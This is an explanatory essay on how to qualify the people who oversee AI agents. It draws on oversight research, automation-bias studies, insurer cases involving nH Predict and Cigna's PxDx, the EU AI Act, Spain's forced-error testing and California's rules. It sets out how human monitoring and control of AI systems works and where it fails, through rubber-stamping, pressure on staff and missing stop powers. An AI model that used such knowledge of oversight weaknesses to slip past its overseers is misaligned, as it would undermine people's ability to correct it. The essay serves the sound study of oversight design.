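# Qualifying the people who oversee AI agents

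## Who oversees AI systems and how people are qualified for a job

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Lawmakers and companies increasingly require a competent person to do this, but few specify how that person should demonstrate competence. Other fields have faced the same problem for decades. Hospitals decide which doctors may perform which operations, and aviation authorities decide who may direct aircraft. Their methods and vocabulary are a reasonable starting point for choosing who oversees an AI system.

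### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as sending payments or changing code, rather than only answering questions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this process in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. For example, when a user asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip, the agent reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, categorises the expense and then, unlike a chatbot, submits it through the company's system. If the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether to look up the expense policy.

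A growing share of AI agent use goes to changing things rather than reading or analysing data. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available tools, which are functions that an agent can call to do any of these. The share of usage that went to tools for changing things rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of these tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing files, and software development accounts for 90% of downloads. Stein also found fast growth in potentially high-stakes actions in areas such as financial transactions. The study measured usage by downloads, which only roughly indicate what agents do with the tools.

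### Oversight and its layers

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a working definition of human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe.

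For oversight to be "deliberate", an organisation has to name the overseer, train that person and give the role a place in its structure. An employee who happens to see an AI system's output is not overseeing it in this sense.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, and they illustrate them with a hospital that uses AI to help read scans:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist corrects an error in the AI-generated report on one patient.
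- Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many cases. A system designer notices that the model's accuracy is drifting and eventually retrains it.
- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer reads patient reports and orders the retraining.

The layers describe roles, and one person can hold several. The radiologist who uses the tool may also be the person who overrides it and reports recurring faults to the designer.

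*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight more narrowly, as supervision by at least one person, typically with authority to influence the system or its effects. It counts adjusting the system's parameters as one form of that influence, but excludes performance monitoring and engineering decisions, even when the overseer also does that work. The wider definition includes the designer and the compliance officer as overseers, and it is hard to see how one qualifying test could suit both them and the radiologist.

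Even within the real-time layer, jobs vary with how much freedom developers give the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An operator drives the work and calls on the agent for help. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

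Annotators do related work, but they mostly judge outputs before a model's release, while a run-time overseer judges actions when the model is already in use. Developers pay annotators, directly or through a contractor, to rate, compare or write AI answers. Developers use the results to test models and to train them, most prominently through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards outputs that people rated highly. A single careless rating has little effect among so many, but a mistake that many annotators share can end up in the behaviour of every copy of the model. An overseer who carelessly approves even one action can cause harm within seconds.

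*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people who do run-time oversight are usually either experts in the task or people trained in how AI systems fail. The same team asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each. Participants had 20 minutes, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The participants knew the subject matter but lacked time and a sense of where the AI system was likely to be wrong.

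### An invented example: the payment reviewer

An invented example will help keep the later questions concrete. A company has an AI agent that reads incoming invoices and proposes payments to suppliers. A human reviewer approves or stops each proposal, and no money moves without approval. About 1 in 200 proposals is faulty. The agent may have proposed to pay the same invoice twice, misread an amount, or accepted new bank details from a fraudster.

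Feng and colleagues would call the reviewer an approver, and Gaube and colleagues would place the reviewer in the real-time layer. Someone else at the company might provide systemic oversight by looking at a month's payments and reconfiguring the agent.

About five in every 1,000 proposals are faulty. A reviewer who approved all of them without reading any would be right about 995 times and stop none of the faulty ones. The reviewer's manager would notice little wrong from day to day, because suppliers would be paid and the queue would stay short.

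Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver role. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated approval requests when a task involves dozens of actions. For coding work, it shows the user the whole plan at the start, so that one careful review replaces many hurried ones. This helps less with payments, because a single invoice can be wrong even when the plan is sound.

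Overseers can also let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks odd. In Anthropic's usage data, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often. They may have a better sense of when to look, but the data don't show that they catch more errors. In the payment example, an interruption after the transfer may be too late.

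### Five steps from applicant to permission

Systems for qualifying people differ in detail, but most have five steps: selection, training, assessment, permission and renewal. A bus company, for example, selects applicants with a clean driving record and trains them on its vehicles. An examiner then assesses each applicant on the road, and a public authority gives those who pass permission to carry passengers. Drivers must renew that permission from time to time.

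*Conformity assessment* (2026) is an international standard that covers the later steps for organisations that certify people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published its third edition in March 2026. In the final draft of that edition, from November 2025, the certification process consists of an application, an assessment, a decision, the issue of a certificate and, later, recertification. It can also include surveillance, which means periodic monitoring of the person's performance while the certificate is valid.

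Several rules in that draft aim to keep training, examination and certification separate. An organisation may require training before certification, but ISO and IEC treat it as a threat to impartiality when the same organisation sells the training and awards the certificate. Trainers have an interest in seeing their own trainees pass, so they may not examine them unless the organisation can show how it controls the conflict of interest. The certifying body may not delegate the final decision.

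Certificates need renewal because skills fade and jobs change. Ireland's accreditation body explains in *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment* that certificates ran for three years under the standard's previous edition. Many occupations also require currency, meaning that a person must have practised or passed a test recently enough to keep a permission. For overseers of AI, the system they supervise changes too. Feng and colleagues propose certificates for agents that specify how much autonomy an agent may have, and the developer would have to renew a certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. A similar rule seems sensible for reviewers, since someone who learned one agent's typical mistakes may not know those of its successor.

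The company in the example could easily skip a step. It might hire an experienced accountant, give them a half-day course on the new software and switch on the "approve" button in their account. This would cover selection, training and permission, but nobody would have seen the accountant catch a faulty payment.

### Words for being allowed and being able

Everyday speech runs together several things that a qualification system has to keep apart.

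| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Any formal evidence that a person meets a stated standard | A degree that a job applicant shows to an employer |
| Licence | Legal permission to do a kind of work, from or on behalf of a public authority | A hairdresser's state licence |
| Certificate | A document in which an organisation attests that a person has met its requirements | A project manager's certificate from a professional body |
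| Privilege | Permission from one institution for one person to do specified tasks there | A warehouse's permission for one employee to drive its forklift |
| Competence | The ability to do a specified task to a stated standard under working conditions | A cook's ability to get every order out correctly on a full Saturday night |
| Authority | The recognised power to overrule or stop something; here, the AI system | A referee's power to stop a match |

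Licences and certificates are both kinds of credential. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses*, distinguishes professional certifications from licences by who issues them. A government agency awards a licence, which gives the holder the legal right to work in an occupation. A non-governmental body awards a certification after an examination, but the certification does not give the holder that right.

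"Certificate" is the most ambiguous of these words. Colleges also award certificates for finishing a course of study, and short courses award them for attendance. The Bureau counts neither as a professional certification. Educational certificates do not expire, and employers do not necessarily accept them as proof that a person can do a job. This distinction will matter as companies begin to offer courses in AI oversight, since a certificate from an online course may show only that the candidate attended.

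This sense of "privilege" comes from hospitals. Under the Joint Commission's *Medical Staff (MS)* (2018), a set of standards from an American hospital accreditor, a hospital's medical staff define what each practitioner may do there and continue to evaluate that practitioner's competence. The payment reviewer's right to approve transfers is also a privilege. One company grants it for one task, and it would not be valid at another firm.

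Even the word "qualified" is ambiguous. ISO and IEC's final draft defines qualification as "demonstrated education, training or work experience", and competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. Under these definitions, a reviewer with an accounting degree and ten years in finance is qualified even if they never notice a faulty payment.

### Why a good record on paper may not be enough

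Part of the difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error it produces, commission and omission. In the payment example, a reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a transfer the agent recommends even though the invoice in front of them contradicts it. A reviewer makes an error of omission by failing to query a strange new supplier because the agent raised no warning.

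The effect can be very large. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These were specialists doing work from their own profession, so seniority alone looks like weak protection. The simulated system was wrong in 30% of the later cases, against 0.5% in the payment example, and the size of the drop may well be different when faults are that rare.

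Rare faults also make it hard to measure how good overseers are, because ordinary work offers few chances to see them catch or miss one. One solution is for a supervisor to mix in test cases with known answers. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that airports use to project stored images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. Many countries require it, both to improve screeners' detection and to identify those who miss too much. Some of the images look unrealistic, which could weaken the method. Annotation companies also plant test cases, which they call gold or golden questions. The payment company could add fake faulty invoices to the reviewer's queue, as long as it blocked payment on any the reviewer missed.

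A company would also like to know whether a reviewer will do well before it appoints them. This requires a test with predictive validity, which is how well test scores forecast later job performance. Researchers usually express it as a correlation between scores and performance, where zero means that the score forecasts nothing and 0.60 indicates a stronger forecast than 0.30 (Simply Psychology, *Predictive Validity*). Calculating this correlation requires a measure of job performance as well as a test score. The US military needed such measures when it set out to link its enlistment standards to how well recruits later did their work. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes sound measures of job performance as necessary but not sufficient for making that link.

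Designers of most licensing and certification exams analyse the job, list what a practitioner must know and test whether candidates have mastered it. They don't try to predict how well a candidate will do the job. This approach is defensible where the profession already agrees on what good practice is. No comparable body of practice exists yet for people who approve an AI agent's payments, so a list of things to know could leave out whatever makes someone check the two-hundredth invoice carefully.

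The company can check the reviewer's degree, course attendance and years of experience in an afternoon. What must be true of the reviewer for "qualified" to mean that faulty payments do not go out?

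## What "qualified" can mean: skill, power to act, or the right to decide

A reviewer who stops faulty payments has to be able to recognise them, and pressing "stop" has to hold the money back. For some decisions, it also matters whether the reviewer should be the one to decide. "Qualified" can refer to the skill, the power to act, or the right to decide, and a person can have some of these without the others.

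### What an annotator's judgement is for

The right to decide is easiest to see in annotators' work. In RLHF, developers combine annotators' rankings of a model's outputs to build a second model that can score any output, then train the first model to score higher. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks why the annotators' rankings should influence the model at all, and finds three possible answers.

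One answer is extension, where annotators try to judge outputs as the designers would, because the designers can't judge every output themselves. The designers have no reason to keep a rating they disagree with, since it was meant to match their own view.

Annotators may instead supply evidence about something the designers don't know. This may be a fact, such as whether a stated drug dose is correct, or a community's beliefs, such as whether most people would find a phrase offensive. Designers who ignore such evidence merely because they disagree with it are being irrational.

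The remaining answer is authority. On this view, the annotators' choices count because of who the annotators are, and the designers have a reason to follow those choices even when they think them mistaken. Coyne compares a group with this authority to a "mini-legislature". A lone annotator doesn't have it, but Coyne thinks a group could acquire it if the group is a random or representative selection of the public and the designers have agreed to defer to it. This authority differs from an overseer's authority to stop a system. For example, a security guard may have the power to switch off a machine but no right to decide what it should make.

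Each answer calls for different people and different checks on them.

| What the judgement is for | Whom to select | How to check them | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Compare their answers with the designers' | Mostly noise, and the designers can overrule it |
| Evidence about a fact | People with expertise in the subject | See whether they agree with one another | Somebody is probably wrong |
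| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Agreement is no guide | Part of the finding, so developers should keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Agreement is no guide | A dispute to settle by a fair rule, perhaps a majority vote |

Developers get into trouble when they mix the rows. If they want to learn a community's views but drop annotators who disagree with the designers, they lose some of the views they wanted to learn. Coyne calls this self-defeat and finds mild cases of it in well-known projects. For example, Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but also ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which made the annotators' judgements less independent. Coyne acknowledges that this may have been necessary in practice.

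Vague instructions cause a related problem. OpenAI once told annotators to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". This left unclear whether they should apply company policy, their own sense of harm, or the standards of their community. If annotators choose differently, their combined ratings don't measure any of the three.

Some combinations work. Coyne borrows the example of a jury, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because courts choose jurors at random. Extension and authority can't combine this way, because a group that must repeat the designers' views has no independent say.

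### From annotators to overseers

Coyne writes only about annotators. Applying the scheme to people who oversee a system in use is an extrapolation, and the fit is uneven.

It works fairly well for the payment reviewer, who does two of these jobs in the same shift. Suppose the agent proposes to reimburse a lavish dinner with clients. The reviewer acts as an extension of the finance director when deciding whether the company's rules allow it, because the director's reading of the rules is the standard and the director can overrule the reviewer. When the reviewer checks whether a set of new bank details belongs to the supplier, the question is factual, and the director's opinion has no bearing on the answer. A sensible test would include both kinds of case and mark them against different answer keys. Tests with known answers seem to suit factual evidence as well as extension, since a planted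 duplicate invoice is a duplicate whatever anyone at the company thinks. Coyne, however, treats tests against the designers' own answers as a sign of the extension model.

The scheme fits less well in other respects. Developers can pool the ratings of many annotators, whereas an overseer often decides alone and immediately. One person's skill therefore matters more, and disagreement shows up only if someone else looks at the same case. Overseers also usually get the right to decide from an employer, or from a law that reserves a decision for a doctor or a judge, and rarely from representing the public.

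Unclear roles cause trouble for overseers too. In the workshops that Faas and colleagues ran on AI grading, some participants looked for points that the AI system had awarded wrongly, others concentrated on borderline cases, and others on the tests they found easy and enjoyable to grade. The researchers had invited them to try different approaches, but participants still asked afterwards for a clear account of their role and responsibilities. An examiner would have to decide which of these jobs the participants were supposed to do before ranking them.

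### Four conditions for effective oversight

Coyne asks whose judgement should count. Sterz and colleagues ask when an overseer reduces risk, and they answer that the overseer must meet four conditions at once.

Causal power means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options" as causal power, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an action that the overseer's workplace disregards by default.

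Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which intervention would help. The overseer can be unsure about some things, as long as they know enough to do the job.

An overseer with self-control can choose any available course of action and follow through. Someone severely short of sleep may lack self-control. A well-rested person may also lack it if the work is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

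An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university's admissions system could meet all the other conditions and use the role to disadvantage applicants of colour.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. They define an overseer as effective if the person is morally responsible and also has fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Employers can still blame overseers who lack control, which is a problem for any credential scheme.

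Competence helps a person meet the conditions on the list, but it isn't one of them and doesn't guarantee them. A competent overseer is more likely to notice what matters, stay attentive and use the controls well, and an incompetent one is unlikely to be effective at all. A certificate of competence therefore gives an employer one good reason to expect effective oversight, but it doesn't show whether the job allows it.

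Sterz and colleagues group the factors that help or hinder an overseer under the system's design, the person and the surroundings. The following division sorts them roughly by what an examiner could check.

| Condition | What a test of the person can show | What depends on the employer or the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Whether the person knows how to use the controls | Whether the controls work, and whether anyone acts on an objection |
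| Epistemic access | Whether the person recognises faults with the right documents at hand | Whether the screen shows those documents, and how long the person has for each case |
| Self-control | Whether the person can concentrate for the length of the test | Shift length, monotony and workload |
| Fitting intentions | Very little, since candidates know what the examiner hopes to see | Targets, bonuses, conflicting duties and the cost of objecting |

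The conditions also affect one another. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. Those without a choice may have known just as much, but people who feel that nothing depends on them have little reason to find out more.

Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether overseers are able to act and whether an intervention is available and viable at that moment. Being able to act includes skill, permission and willingness. Viability depends on factors such as effort, delay and cost. A company can pass or fail on viability with the same overseer.

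### An expert with no power to stop the system

Suppose the company hires a fraud investigator with twenty years' experience to watch the payment agent. The agent sends payments every hour, but the investigator's objections go to an inbox that a manager opens each morning. The investigator would pass any test of spotting faulty invoices but still stop very few of them from being paid. To discover the problem, someone would have to trace an objection through to see whether it stopped the payment.

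Real cases tend to be less clear-cut, because staff may be free to disagree with a system but face consequences for doing so. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to project how long patients would need nursing-home care. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated how the company used these projections. The Online Journalism Awards site's summary of their series describes employees who felt that the technology was taking away their medical discretion. NaviHealth had set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, which is less than five hours on a 20-day stay, and staff faced pressure to follow the projections or lose their jobs.

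The *Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth similarly alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the projections. A NaviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the company uses the tool as a guide, not to make coverage determinations. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the suit has no merit. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that the case has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information.

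If the allegations are true, it is debatable which condition failed. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and a decision that gets someone dismissed is extremely unattractive. On that reading, the employees kept their causal power, but the threat affected their intentions. Gaube and colleagues would probably say that intervening was no longer viable. On either account, a test of the employees' clinical knowledge would not have revealed the problem.

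### A licensed doctor who signs in seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the health insurer Cigna denied claims through a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. PxDx finds claims whose diagnosis is not one for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary, and sends them to company doctors. According to internal documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed off in batches without seeing patient records. "We literally click and submit," one said. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed the rejection of a $350 vitamin D test until an outside reviewer found the test medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

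Cigna (2023) called the press coverage a misrepresentation. It described PxDx as simple software, without artificial intelligence, that matches codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that patients have already received. It said that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process and that its doctors have no incentive to deny the rest. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that the doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial.

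The exact average may not matter much. One doctor's monthly scorecards, which ProPublica saw, showed 121,000 denials in January and February 2022. If the count is right, a doctor who did nothing else for the two months' roughly 340 working hours would have had about ten seconds for each claim, enough to compare two codes but hardly enough to read a patient's file.

Whether ten seconds is too little depends on what the doctor's signature is for. If the doctor only applies Cigna's coverage policy, as in Coyne's extension model, the job may require only comparing codes, and it is hard to see why it needs a doctor. If the doctor must judge whether this patient needed this test, they need the patient's records. Patients who sued Cigna take the second view. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Cigna argued it had met its health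 plans' requirements because its doctors were the ones using the algorithm. The judge held that the plans don't let an algorithm decide, even if "a medical director pushes the button".

The judge ruled on whether the case could go ahead, not on whether the patients' account is true. The judge also dismissed their claims for wrongful denial of benefits. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the court had set the trial for November 2027.

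The doctors were licensed, and they might well have judged most of these claims soundly with the records open and ten minutes for each. But a licence is evidence only that someone is able to oversee, not that they are doing it. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who did the checking. She reviewed a different set of cases, which nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. By her own account, she read patients' records and medical studies, and caught mistakes such as a newborn's file that listed the mother as the patient. She also cleared fewer cases than many of her peers, and in late 2020 her bosses warned her to work faster or risk losing her job. Cigna could see her speed in its figures, but it would have needed someone to recheck the files to find out how many wrongful denials she had prevented.

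### A skilled reviewer who gains from approval

Conflicts of interest can be much more ordinary than a threat of dismissal. Suppose the payment reviewer earns a bonus when the company pays its suppliers within 30 days. Stopping a proposal puts the bonus at risk, while approving a faulty one harms the reviewer only if somebody later finds the fault. Because 199 of every 200 proposals are sound, the reviewer can also tell themselves, usually correctly, that a doubtful one is probably fine.

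Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who must find the best candidates and also watch an AI hiring tool for unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper. The manager may then have intentions that suit hiring but not oversight.

An examination would probably miss this, since no bonus depends on the answers. Planting faults in the reviewer's ordinary queue would reveal more, because the bonus applies there. But a low score would not show whether the reviewer was biased, tired or rushed. The company would do better to change the bonus, or to give the job to someone outside the department, since the department's results depend on prompt payment.

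Paperwork can also give overseers a stake in what they decide. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report each time they override a system may stop overriding it, especially when they doubt they could explain the decision. A company could even out the burden by also asking for reasons for a sample of approvals. Some overseers make the opposite mistake and reject sound outputs to feel needed.

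### A panel of ordinary people

Expertise may be the wrong qualification for some questions. A developer asks 200 randomly chosen members of the public whether a chatbot should reproduce the offensive words in popular songs. Coyne classes offensiveness as a question about community standards, so the panel's answers are evidence, much like a poll's, rather than an exercise of authority. Coyne reserves authority for questions where democratic legitimacy is at stake, such as whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer.

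If 120 panel members find the words acceptable and 80 don't, a developer who wants evidence learns that 40% of the public objects, and may decide to act on the objection. A developer who has given the panel authority must follow the majority, at least if everyone accepted majority rule beforehand. In both cases, disagreeing with the majority doesn't make the 80 unqualified, and removing them to improve agreement would make the panel useless. A simple majority could also hide the view of a small group that the words insult.

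A panel member still needs to understand the question and pay attention, so a developer can reasonably screen out people who click at random. Otherwise, the qualification belongs to the panel and to the way the developer chose it, so no single member could take it to another job. A developer who describes the panel as the decision-maker but quietly overrules it hasn't given it the right to decide. Coyne warns that this can amount to "responsibility laundering", in which developers appear to hand over responsibility that they keep.

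Panels are also too slow to operate a stop button. In practice, a panel might set a rule in advance, and individual moderators would apply it case by case. The moderators would be extending the panel's judgement, so the company could fairly test them against the panel's answers.

### What a credential has to name

A person can be qualified to apply a panel's rule without having the authority to make one. Someone can also judge claims well from full records but be unable to do so with only ten seconds for each. A credential therefore applies only to a particular role, and it needs to state the task, system, setting, standard and period it covers.

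The payment reviewer's task might be to approve or stop supplier payments of up to €50,000, while the finance director decides how to interpret the expense rules. The system is one version of one agent. The setting includes at most 30 proposals an hour, access to the supplier's past invoices, a "stop" button that holds the money, and no bonus for speed. The standard might be to catch at least 18 of 20 planted faults while wrongly stopping no more than 2 in 100 sound payments. The period might be a year, or less if the company replaces the agent.

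These figures are invented, and a company would need evidence to choose its own. An outside examiner could vouch for the reviewer's score, but the employer would have to do so for the setting. If the company later doubles the number of proposals per hour, the credential will no longer describe the job, even though the reviewer's skills haven't changed.

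## What laws and standards require of an overseer

Most laws that mention overseers require competence in general terms and let employers decide what it consists of. A few require a specific degree, licence or exam. The European Union's AI Act, which covers more kinds of work than most of these laws, takes the general approach. It places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them in their work.

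### AI literacy for staff in general

Article 4 sets the Act's weakest duty, which also covers the most people. It deals with the "AI literacy" of anyone who operates or uses an AI system on an organisation's behalf. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

The AI Act originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026, weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The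 European Parliament and Council explain that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and added to the burden on smaller firms.

This may be all the Act requires for the payment reviewer, because it does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk use. The company could send the reviewer on a short course and would not have to check whether they learned anything.

### Five abilities for overseers of high-risk systems

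The Act requires more for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a tool that ranks and filters job applicants is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision. A recruiter who checks such a tool is therefore a better example here than the payment reviewer.

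Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do. The right-hand column gives invented examples.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults | Knows that the tool handles foreign degrees badly, and notices when it starts to score them all low |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembers that a high score can make a weak application look better |
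| Interpret the output correctly | Knows that a score of 80 is a ranking and not an 80% chance of success in the job |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interviews an applicant whom the tool rejected |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Pauses the tool before it emails 300 rejections |

Article 14 lists what overseers should be able to do, but its requirements apply to the system. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do these things. Clear instructions and a working stop button could meet much of this requirement, even if a particular recruiter never reads the instructions.

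The item on automation bias is also modest. It requires only awareness of the tendency, and people who are aware of it can still give in to it. For example, a recruiter could explain automation bias correctly in an interview and still approve a bad suggestion from the tool.

### The duty to choose a competent person

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*, online edition).

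The requirement covers authority and support as well as skill. Authority is close to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and support could include enough time and the right documents.

What Article 26 requires depends largely on how "necessary" is interpreted, because the article doesn't name a qualification, a test or a renewal period. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart shows who holds the job and perhaps whom they report to, but it is weak evidence that they have authority and doesn't show whether they are competent.

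Article 26 also requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. These logs could provide better evidence. If they record both the tool's suggestion and the recruiter's decision, an inspector could see how often the recruiter disagreed and how long each decision took. The inspector would still have to recheck some applications to learn whether the recruiter was right.

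### Two people for remote biometric identification

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms one in ten false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only about one false match in 100. If the same lookalikes fool both, the figure could stay close to one in ten. Two colleagues with the same training, looking at the same blurred image, may well make many of the same mistakes. Separate verification at least prevents one from copying the other.

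The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can deprive someone of their liberty.

### When the duties apply

The Omnibus left Articles 14 and 26 as they were but postponed them, partly because the technical standards meant to support them were late. For uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, the articles apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

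Most systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design might therefore never have to assign a competent overseer under Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The EU AI Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying both articles. These could define "necessary competence" more precisely, but the duty itself would still come from the Act's general wording.

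### Spain's forced errors and the draft standards

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a way to test overseers in its non-binding guide to Article 14. The AI system would have a "forced error" mode, in which it deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether its staff notice them.

One of the guide's examples is a smart insulin pump whose doses a doctor must approve. In forced error mode, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor must recognise the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. Passing this test takes more than awareness of automation bias, because knowing the term is not enough to correct the dose.

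AESIA assigns the provider to build the forced error mode and the deployer to use it before launch and in staff training. The agency also wants an assessment to accompany training. In the insulin example, it recommends continuous evaluation, with particular attention to new versions of the system. It doesn't suggest a pass mark or say how many errors to plant.

AESIA restricts forced errors to test environments because an error planted in live use could cause a real one. This is sensible for insulin dosing, but people who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they do in ordinary work. Where a missed error can do no harm, planting errors in ordinary work, as airports do, avoids this problem.

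European standards bodies are working on more detailed rules. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by Germany's standards organisation, DIN, is the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. Its contents include separate clauses on awareness and on testing for automation bias, as well as clauses on reaction times, overload and training material. However, the only clause whose title mentions competency requirements concerns people who review remote biometric identification. DIN took public comments on the draft until 7 October 2026.

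The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may help the maker of a hiring tool more than the employer who must choose a recruiter to oversee it.

An international standard is also in preparation. ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), reached full draft stage in November 2025, and the German comment period closed in February 2026. As its title indicates, it offers guidance, which an employer could use to design an oversight job, but it is unlikely to include a test that a candidate can pass or fail.

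Standards bodies can write competence requirements for people. iTeh Standards' *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025) lists a 26-page European draft of such requirements, with publication planned for July 2027. An AI ethicist typically advises an organisation on how to use AI, whereas an overseer may have to stop a particular output within seconds.

### California: what counts as human involvement

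California's privacy regulator defines when a human reviewer counts. Its rules on automated decisions cover significant matters such as loans, housing and jobs, and businesses must comply from January 2027. The rules apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The business must then tell people about the technology and often let them opt out.

A business falls outside these duties if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, must review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

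The requirement to review and analyse is unusual because it concerns what the reviewer does in each case. A highly qualified person who approves decisions in batches without opening the files would not meet it, though their qualifications might appear to satisfy Article 26(2) of the AI Act.

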